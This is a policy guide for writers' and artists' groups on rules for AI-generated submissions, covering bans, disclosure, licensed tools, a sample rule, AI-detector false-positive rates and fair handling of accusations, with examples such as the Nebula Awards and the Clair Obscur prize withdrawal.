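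A total ban is easy to explain, and it deals with competition, flooding and loss of craft. It also lets visitors know what they are looking at. The main difficulty is the word "partially" in Comic-Con's rule. If Holm paints a fox by hand and uses an AI eraser to remove a smudge from the scan, she has arguably broken it. A total ban would also exclude Hans Furer's paintings based on a model of his own work, although nobody took anything from him.

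The Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers Association (SFWA), which runs the Nebula Awards, struggled with the same word in December 2025. *On the Nebula Awards Rules for Our Current Nominations Cycle* (SFWA, 2025) declared works "wholly written" with large language models ineligible. Authors who had used one at any point had to disclose it, and voters would decide whether it mattered. Later that day, *AMENDED RULES for the Nebula Awards* (Ristau, 2025) replaced this with a ban on works written "either wholly or partially" by such tools. Authors still had to disclose any use during the writing process, but disclosing it now disqualified the work. SFWA apologised three days later.

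SFWA's stated reason was that the awards honour human-created work. Neither announcement mentioned training data, but in a survey SFWA opened that month, respondents could say that generative AI had no ethical use for writers, partly because "this technology was developed through piracy".

The second rule is stricter, but it gives authors less reason to be honest. A novelist who had asked a chatbot for the name of a moon could admit it under the first rule and voters could ignore it, but under the second she would lose the nomination. Jane Friedman's *Nebula Awards prohibit LLM use at any point during the writing process* (2025) quotes the science fiction reporter Jason Sanford, who warned against a "witch hunt" over minor uses. The writer Erin Underwood argued in an open letter that some uses should not affect eligibility.

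Other organizations have cited AI's training data as a reason for banning it. Members of the Science Fiction and Fantasy Poetry Association voted to exclude generated work from its publications and awards. According to Locus' *SFPA Announcement* (2024), the association wouldn't support "tools built on the exploitation of other people's creative work" without consent or compensation. IFWG Publishing, a small press, gives several reasons in *A Public Announcement Concerning Generative AI* (IFWG Publishing, 2026). It wants to avoid "slop" and work that "steals images and words from other creatives", and it doesn't want its editors to waste time rejecting generated submissions.

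Inkarnate makes map-drawing software for fantasy role-playing games. Its chief executive indicated that a planned marketplace would accept labelled AI art, so that customers could "vote with their wallets". Weeks later the company banned AI art. According to Geek Native, the company said that most popular generators don't publish their training data, so "there is no way to verify the image authors, or copyright status". But customers were also angry about a price rise and an advertisement that featured AI art, so this may not have been its only reason.

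The reasons the poets and Inkarnate give don't apply to everything they ban, because their bans also cover tools trained on fully documented and licensed data. A group can still defend such a ban by arguing that checking each tool is too much work. It should state that reason, or members will reasonably ask for an exception when a licensed tool appears.

### Banning it above a threshold

In January 2026, Bandcamp, where musicians sell directly to listeners, banned music generated "wholly or in substantial part" by AI. It also forbids using AI to impersonate other artists or styles. Richards, in *Bandcamp bans all music made with AI from platform*, quotes the company as saying that human connection is a vital part of music and that fans should have confidence that humans made what they find there. The company's reasons didn't include training data, so the ban would also apply to music from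 a generator trained entirely on licensed songs.

Ars Technica's *Bandcamp bans purely AI-generated music from its platform* (2026) points out that the "substantial" threshold leaves room for musicians who use AI for minor help, such as cleaning up audio. But "substantial" is vague. If a singer writes and performs a song over a generated drum part, one moderator might say the drums are only one instrument, while another might say they run through the whole track.

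A percentage limit on AI-generated text is less precise than it seems. The Authors Guild, an American writers' organization, has drafted a contract clause for publishers that requires authors to disclose any AI-generated text and limits how much they can include. Kill Zone Blog (2026) reproduces the clause, which offers a choice of two limits, "de minimis" (too little to matter) or 5 percent. In a 90,000-word novel, 5 percent is 4,500 words, enough for a complete chapter. The percentage is also hard to check, because a manuscript doesn't show which sentences came from a chatbot. If the author rewrote half the words on a generated page, the author and publisher could disagree about whether to count the whole page, half of it or none.

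The Authors Guild uses the vaguer standard for its Human Authored mark, which writers can print on their books. Its *Human Authored FAQ* suggests a useful test for AI editing, which is to ask whether a human editor who made the same changes would have a claim to co-authorship. Correcting commas wouldn't give the editor that claim, but rewriting every paragraph might.

The mark is meant to show readers that a person wrote the book, and has nothing to do with training data. A novelist could plan her plot with a chatbot trained on pirated novels and still qualify. In *Shy Girl and the AI Authorship Question*, the Authors Guild does object to the training, telling writers that anyone who uses one of the major language models is supporting a product based on theft. So writers who want to avoid such products can't rely on the mark to identify like-minded colleagues.

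### A separate category

A separate category lets people show generated work without competing directly with people who don't use AI. National Novel Generation Month, for example, is an event for computer-generated texts of more than 50,000 words, and *A Glance at NaNoGenMo 2024* says it inspires a wide range of projects. Participants have no reason to hide that their text is generated, and the organizers have no reason to check for AI.

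This works best when people want to enter the category. Cubebrush, a marketplace for 3D models and digital art supplies, tried a much less attractive version in 2025. Sellers have to tag AI products, which then disappear from search results and from the sellers' own shop pages, so customers can reach them only through a direct link (Thacker, 2025, *Cubebrush bans AI content from its online marketplace*). Cubebrush says it ultimately wants an AI-free marketplace, and it applies the same rule however the seller's tool was trained.

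A Cubebrush seller who labels her work honestly therefore loses nearly all her passing customers, while one who mislabels it keeps them until somebody notices. The company deletes mislabelled products and permanently bans repeat offenders. Without penalties like these, only honest sellers will put their work in a category that nobody wants to be in.

A separate category also takes up space and prize money, and a group that receives three generated entries a year probably doesn't need one. Nor will a separate category satisfy members who think the training wronged them, because the group would still be displaying the results. Comic-Con's old rule amounted to a separate category for work that wasn't for sale, and artists still objected to it.

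### Requiring disclosure

Steam, Valve's online shop for computer games, lets developers sell games that contain AI material but requires them to describe it. Valve's *Content Survey* distinguishes material made during development from material that AI generates during play. For material generated during play, developers must explain how they will stop the AI from producing illegal content.

In January 2026 Valve narrowed Steam's AI disclosure form. PC Gamer's *Steam updates AI disclosure form* reports that developers don't have to mention tools, such as coding assistants, that only make their work more efficient. According to GosuGamers' *Steam revises AI policy while keeping generative content disclosure intact*, they must still answer yes or no to whether any content for the game, its store page or its other Steam material is AI-generated. The rule covers artwork, sound, story and translation.

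Valve wants to inform customers and keep out illegal or infringing content. It acknowledges that many artists are "rightfully concerned about exploitation and misuse", but the form doesn't ask what the AI was trained on. A player who objects only to unlicensed training can learn that a game's backgrounds were made with AI, but still can't tell whether to avoid the game.

Disclosure lets people with different objections make their own choices, and organizers don't have to decide whether AI is art. But labels can hurt people who used very little AI, and they don't limit how much generated work people submit, as ArtStation discovered.

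ArtStation is a portfolio site where professional artists look for work. In December 2022, users covered its front page with crossed-out "AI" logos after what PC Gamer's *World's biggest art portfolio site embroiled in user protest against AI art* describes as a deluge of generated pictures. Some were also angry about scraping. In *ArtStation is waiting for this to blow over*, a protester called happyrock wrote that "AI scraping is theft" and that generated images had no place on a site for professionals.

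ArtStation's owner, Epic Games, replied that its guidelines didn't prohibit AI tools, and introduced a "NoAI" tag that artists could add to their pictures to refuse their use in AI training. ArtStation's *NoAI Tagging on Projects* (2022) explained that the tag was off by default because the company didn't want to become "a gatekeeper" that stifled AI research and business. An artist who left it off was neither allowing nor forbidding training. This angered users further, and some deleted their accounts.

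In September 2026, a month after KitBash bought the site, ArtStation switched the tag on for all new and existing work. 80 Level's *ArtStation Will Block AI Crawlers From Scraping Artists' Work* reports that the company is also working with Cloudflare, an internet security firm, to block AI crawlers. Artists who want their pictures used for training can switch the tag off.

ArtStation explicitly made this change because of training data, but the change covers what leaves the site, not what people upload. The site still accepts AI pictures, although AI products in its shop must carry a "CreatedWithAI" tag. It admits that labels and filters haven't stopped generated pictures from burying other work. When one artist asked why it didn't ban them, the company gave no reason, according to Creative Bloq, but said it was working on better discovery tools and on how to handle complex workflows without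 hurting artists. After nearly four years, ArtStation has done most of what protesters wanted about scraping but hasn't stopped the flood of AI pictures.

In April 2026, a shop called 3DShards replaced its disclosure rule with a ban on new products made with AI. Its announcement, which a customer copied into the forum thread *Seriously?* (MargyThunderstorm, 2025), says the vendors made the decision together and gives craft as the reason. Older AI products stay on sale with detailed labels, so the shop didn't punish anyone for following the previous rule. Any group that tightens its policy should treat earlier work the same way.

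### Admitting only licensed tools

This is the obvious choice for members like Holm, who mainly mind that nobody asked them. KPBS (2025) reports that in an open letter, authors asked American publishers not to release books written with AI tools built on copyrighted work without authors' consent or compensation. In 2025, more than 1,100 people signed a petition supporting the letter in under a day. The authors also asked publishers to promise never to release books "created by machines", so a licensed tool wouldn't have met all their requests.

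The Authors Guild has given similar advice about covers and audiobooks. An earlier version of its *AI Best Practices for Authors* advises writers who use AI for these to prefer a service that uses licensed content, such as Adobe Firefly. This is harder to follow for text because, according to the Guild's summary of its May 2026 update, every major commercial language model was trained on books without the authors' permission.

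The rule is difficult to enforce because a finished work doesn't show what its model was trained on. If two members submit watercolour foxes, one made with a generator trained on licensed images and the other with Midjourney, a judge might not be able to tell which is which by looking. The organizers have to trust what members tell them or ask for records, such as the generator's name and version, the prompt, the original output and the date. A subscription receipt is weak evidence, because a person can pay for one generator and use another.

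Somebody also has to keep a list of accepted tools. That person can draw it up using the five questions for checking a claim of "ethically trained", but would have to check again whenever a developer releases a new version, and some apps offer both licensed and unlicensed models. A small group could manage a list of two or three named versions, reviewed once a year. The group should then say openly that the rule relies mostly on members' honesty.

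### Having no rule

A group can also let each member decide whether to use these tools. This suits a club that has no prizes, sells nothing and doesn't publish, and it avoids many arguments about minor tools such as spellcheckers. The drawback is that members will find out one another's views by accident, perhaps when someone reads a generated poem to other poets.

National Novel Writing Month, known as NaNoWriMo, challenged people to write 50,000 words every November. In 2023 it allowed AI but said that using ChatGPT to write the whole novel "would defeat the purpose of the challenge". According to 404 Media's *NaNoWriMo Says Condemning AI Is 'Classist and Ableist'*, the organization said in a 2024 statement that it neither supported nor condemned any approach to writing. But it added that categorical condemnation of AI "has classist and ableist undertones", because some writers need help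 that others don't.

The novelist Daniel José Older resigned from NaNoWriMo's writers' board. So did another member, who called generative models "plagiarism machines" in Scribendi's *No More NaNoWriMo* (2024). She objected partly to how the models were trained, which NaNoWriMo's argument about access hadn't addressed. Jane Friedman's *NaNoWriMo really steps in it with AI statement* observes that the organization devoted far more of its statement to anti-AI sentiment than to being neutral. The writing centre Ad Astra blames the policy for destroying the programme, but Ad Astra isn't neutral, because it launched a competing event.

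AI helps some disabled writers, and a group may want to say so. But telling members that their objection is a prejudice isn't neutral. A group that wants no rule could write: "We have no policy on AI. Please be considerate of members who feel strongly about it either way."

### Deciding what counts as "made with AI"

Most disputes about a ban will concern ordinary software, which three existing sets of rules treat differently. The table compares the Nebula guidance in SFWA's *Advocacy Corner* (2026), the Human Authored mark, and the form Amazon requires self-publishing authors to fill in, as the Guild's earlier guidance describes it.

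| What the writer does | Nebula Awards | Human Authored mark | Amazon's form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks spelling | Allowed | Allowed | No disclosure |
| Has a chatbot change a passage's tone | Disqualifies | Depends how much text changes | No disclosure |
| Brainstorms a plot with a chatbot | Disqualifies on the rule's wording, but the guidance doesn't mention it | Allowed if no AI text ends up in the book | Not mentioned |
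| Has AI translate the book | Probably disqualifies | The translation wouldn't qualify | Must disclose |

The brainstorming row shows how an award's rule can be unclear. The Nebula rule disqualifies a work if its author used a language model "at any point", while the guidance lists only uses that create or transform text. A novelist who talked through her ending with a chatbot can't tell from these whether she is eligible and would have to ask the awards commissioner.

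Translation is awkward because a generative tool chooses every word, even though the story and images are the writer's. A blanket ban would be hard on a member who writes well in Polish and badly in English. Treating the translation as ordinary help would be unfair to human translators and mislead readers who admire the phrasing. The best compromise for a small group is to print the translation, credit the tool, and keep the original on file.

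A community can judge edits to pictures and recordings by whether the tool removed a fault or invented something that the audience will take for the artist's work. Removing dust from Holm's scan adds nothing to her fox. If the tool fills in a torn corner, it adds a few leaves that Holm didn't draw, and she should disclose this in a sentence. If it paints a forest behind the fox, it adds most of the picture, so the result is a generated picture that includes her hand-drawn fox.

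### A sample rule

Suppose a group of 60 writers and illustrators publishes an anthology, awards a small prize and runs a spring fair. Most members want these kept for human work. Several use chatbots for research, two write in other languages, and nobody has time to investigate developers. The following rule would suit them:

1. This rule covers work that members submit to the anthology, the prize or the fair. It doesn't cover what they make or post elsewhere.
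2. A work is "made with AI" if a generative tool produced any of the words, images or sounds in the finished piece, even if somebody then reworded, traced or painted over them. We don't accept such work, apart from the uses in point 4.
3. You may use these without telling us: spelling and punctuation checkers, dictation, screen readers, and tools that remove dust, noise or colour faults.
4. You may use AI for these if you tell us: research, brainstorming and feedback, as long as none of the tool's wording or imagery appears in the piece; translating your own writing, if you send us the original too; and small repairs, such as filling in a torn corner.
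5. Tell us the tool's name and version, what it did, and which part of the work it affected. We will print this beside the work for translations and repairs. We will keep the rest private.
6. If somebody else edited, designed or translated your work, ask them what they used before you submit it.
7. If we have a question about your work, we will ask you before we decide anything. We will never penalise anyone because of a detector's result alone.
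8. We will vote on this rule again every January. Work that we accepted under an older rule stays accepted.

The group should print its reason above the rule, such as "We want our anthology, prize and fair to show what our members can make themselves." That reason would lead to the same rule even if developers had licensed all their training data. Members who also object to how developers obtained the data can say so, but the rule doesn't depend on their being right.

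Point 5 keeps brainstorming private because printing it would single out the member for something readers can't see in the finished piece. The editors still need to know, in case somebody later complains. Point 2 covers tracing because a member could otherwise generate a dragon, trace the outline in ink and truthfully say that she had drawn every line.

Point 6 addresses a problem raised by Mia Ballard's horror novel *Shy Girl*. The publisher Hachette cancelled its American edition in March 2026 and stopped selling it in Britain after allegations that AI had written it, as Wall (2026) describes in *A popular horror novel was pulled over AI concerns*. Ballard denied using AI to write the book and said that somebody she had hired to edit it had used AI. An author can't disclose AI use that her editor never told her about, so the group should treat failing to ask an editor as a smaller fault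 than lying.

If members care mainly about permission, the group can replace the second sentence of point 2 with: "We accept such work only if every generative tool you used is on our list. Keep your prompts and the original outputs until we announce the results." Point 4 would then need the same condition, because otherwise a member could brainstorm with a chatbot that isn't on the list. The group would also have to maintain the list.

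### What a detector's result is worth

Even a good AI detector will produce many false accusations if an organizer runs a thousand entries through it and most entrants are honest. Jane Friedman's *Detecting AI Writing* reports on a publishing panel which heard that excellent detectors exist but aren't completely accurate. They work better on longer samples and on text that hasn't been through a "humanizer", a program that rewrites AI text to disguise it.

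Suppose 5 percent of 1,000 entries are AI-made, and a detector catches 90 percent of those and wrongly flags 2 percent of the rest. It flags 45 of the 50 AI entries and 19 of the other 950. Of the 64 people flagged, 19 did nothing wrong, which is about 30 percent. The detector's 2 percent error rate is the share of human entries it flags, so an organizer who concluded from it that each accusation is 98 percent certain would be wrong.

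The second figure depends heavily on how much AI work comes in:

| AI-made entries in 1,000 | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flagged entrants who are innocent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 20 | 69% |
| 50 | 45 | 19 | 30% |
| 200 | 180 | 16 | 8% |
| 500 | 450 | 10 | 2% |

A detector is therefore least reliable in a group whose members mostly follow the rule. The organizer also doesn't know which row applies to her group, because she is using the detector to find out how many entries are AI-made.

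The risk also adds up for people who submit often. If each honest submission independently has a 2 percent chance of a false flag, a poet who sends out 20 pieces a year has about a one in three chance (1 − 0.98^20) of being falsely flagged at least once. In practice the chances aren't independent, because if her style resembles a chatbot's, a detector may flag her repeatedly, and a second detector may make the same mistake.

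If someone is trying to hide their use of AI, a clean result from a text detector is weak evidence that they didn't use it. In the author-imitation experiment, the detector Pangram missed nearly all the passages from fine-tuned models. Text detectors also can't tell whether a model's developer licensed its training data, so even a perfect detector is no use for enforcing a rule about where training data came from.

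The Authors Guild doesn't use a detector for its Human Authored mark because it knows of no truly reliable one. It relies on authors' signed statements, identity checks and the threat of legal action. A small group can't threaten a trademark suit, but a signed statement is still useful because it makes people read the rule, and they can't later claim they thought generated covers were allowed.

If the group does use a detector, it should use it only to decide whom to ask for more information. With ten honest finalists each year, a detector that wrongly flags 2 percent would flag at least one of them in about one year in five. The group could avoid most of this problem by asking every finalist for drafts, which singles nobody out.

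### A withdrawn prize

In December 2025 the Indie Game Awards took back two prizes, including Game of the Year, from *Clair Obscur: Expedition 33*. The rule, as quoted by The A.V. Club, is that "games developed using generative AI are strictly ineligible for nomination". The developer, Sandfall Interactive, had agreed when it entered that it hadn't used generative AI, but on the day of the ceremony it confirmed that it had used AI art during production.

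The amount of AI material seems to have been small. PC Gamer's *Indie Game Awards pulls two awards from Clair Obscur* reports that players spotted what looked like AI-generated textures soon after the game's April release, and that the studio removed them, describing one in its notes as a placeholder. GamesBeat says custom work replaced the AI material within five days. In the summer, a co-founder told the Spanish newspaper *El País* that the studio had used some AI, but not much. So the organizers could have found out months before the ceremony.

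Video Games Chronicle reports that *Clair Obscur*'s prizes went to the runners-up, *Blue Prince* and *Sorry We're Closed*. The organizers cited their "hard stance" against generative AI and the studio's earlier assurance. They didn't rely on where the AI's training data came from.

Whether or not the rule is a good one, the decision applied it correctly, because the rule covered how a studio developed its game and not just what players could still see. A threshold like Bandcamp's would probably have allowed a large game with a few textures that were later replaced. Steam would have required the studio to disclose the textures while they were in the game, but would still have let it sell the game.

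The false assurance made the case easier to decide. If the entry form had asked "Did anyone use generative AI at any stage, including for placeholders you later replaced?", an honest studio would have been less likely to give a wrong answer. The organizers could also have ruled on eligibility before the ceremony, so the runners-up wouldn't have learned from a correction that they had won.

### A disputed accusation

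Jerry Falade, a doctoral student in chemistry, was about to publish his first crime novel in 2026. Minotaur Books had offered a reported $2.4 million for two books after an auction with fourteen bidders. People who had read the manuscript began saying it looked AI-written, and on 29 July his agents withdrew it.

Falade denies using AI. SmarterArticles' *Guilty Until Proven Human* (2026) reports that he offered time-stamped drafts, notes and dated WhatsApp messages about the book. His agent, Marc Gerald, said the agency had discussed AI use with Falade when it submitted the book and could no longer substantiate what he had told it. The agency also indicated that parts of his account had changed. According to *You Will Be Accused of Using AI* (Illingworth, 2026), Falade told a reporter that there were rumours but "no one asked me anything".

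These accounts are hard to reconcile, and no independent examiner has published a finding on the drafts. It would be wrong to conclude either that AI wrote the book or that the agency ignored conclusive evidence. An agent who no longer trusts what an author told her may reasonably decline to sell his book. But because that decision can do him so much harm, she should first tell him her specific doubts and give him time to answer them.

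A similar dispute followed in November, this time over an AI detector's result. Entangled Text's *Agent pulls debut Wild Horse Country after a Pangram flag* (2026) reports that Kathryn O'Connor Mertens's agent withdrew her romance novel after a British publisher's scan suggested it might be AI-generated. She says she wrote it herself and has 11 drafts. The scan alone can't establish whether she did, for the same reason it can't establish whether a person wrote a flagged competition entry.

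### Hearing an accusation fairly

The Scholarly Kitchen's *From Detection to Disclosure* (2025) reports advice for academic journals that also suits other communities. Editors should ask authors about AI use, avoid rejecting a manuscript on suspicion alone, and keep any action proportionate to the evidence. If the author can't answer the concerns, the editor may still reject the paper.

Bandcamp, by contrast, reserves the right to remove music "on suspicion" of being generated. It has some excuse, since it receives far more uploads than its staff can discuss, but that excuse doesn't apply to a group of 60 people who know one another. The group's organizers should tell the member what the concern is and which passage or part of the picture prompted it, and give her two weeks to reply. They should keep the matter private in the meantime, since even a mistaken accusation can end friendships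 or lose an illustrator a client.

Two people who aren't competing for the prize should then look at her evidence. A writer can show earlier drafts, a document's version history, notes or emails to friends. An illustrator can show paper sketches or a layered file, in which the sketch, ink and colour are separate. The reviewers can also ask how the work developed. Someone who spent three months on a story can usually explain why she cut a character or moved a scene.

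None of this is conclusive. Several companies now sell software that records an author's typing, according to 凤凰网's *AI写作指控席卷出版业* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *Wired* report. But Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, points out that a person can copy out AI text by hand or use a program that imitates typing. An illustrator can trace a generated picture onto new layers. Honest people may lack records because they write on paper, overwrite one file or throw away their sketches.

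Even so, asking for drafts is much better than relying on the detector. Suppose that of the 64 flagged entrants in the example, 18 of the 19 innocent ones can produce convincing drafts, and so can 9 of the 45 who used AI, by faking them. If the organizers disqualify only the 37 who can't produce convincing drafts, they wrongly punish one person instead of 19, but 9 of the flagged AI entries stay in the competition. Although these numbers are invented, most small groups should accept that sort of tradeoff, since a generated story in an anthology does less damage than a false charge of cheating.

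Organizers should not treat missing drafts as proof that a member used AI, because an innocent person may not have kept any. If the only other evidence against her is a detector's flag, they should accept her statement that she didn't use it. They could ask her to keep drafts next year. Better grounds for a penalty would be a file that still contains the chatbot's reply to the prompt, a close match to an AI output she posted elsewhere, or her own admission.

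The penalty should depend mainly on whether she hid anything. If she misunderstood the rule about translation, she can correct the disclosure or withdraw the piece. If she knowingly submitted a generated story as her own, she should lose the prize and perhaps the right to enter for a year. A permanent ban makes sense for someone who does this repeatedly. Cubebrush similarly closes shops that keep mislabelling their products.

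Conventions have less time to decide. Artist Tiana Oreglia told 404 Media that a seller caught with AI art at a convention that prohibits it can expect to be banned, and in September 2025 Dragon Con's organizers had police escort one such seller out. A coordinator at a weekend fair may have to decide about a disputed dragon print within an hour. She can reasonably ask the seller to put it under the table for the day, but any decision to bar him next year can wait until he has had a chance to send his files.

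He should also be able to appeal to someone other than the coordinator. At SFWA, an author who disagrees with the Nebula commissioner can appeal to a rules committee and then to the board. In a group of 60, one member who took no part in the first decision is enough. If the appeal succeeds, the group should restore the prize or the table and correct any announcement it made in the same place and just as prominently.
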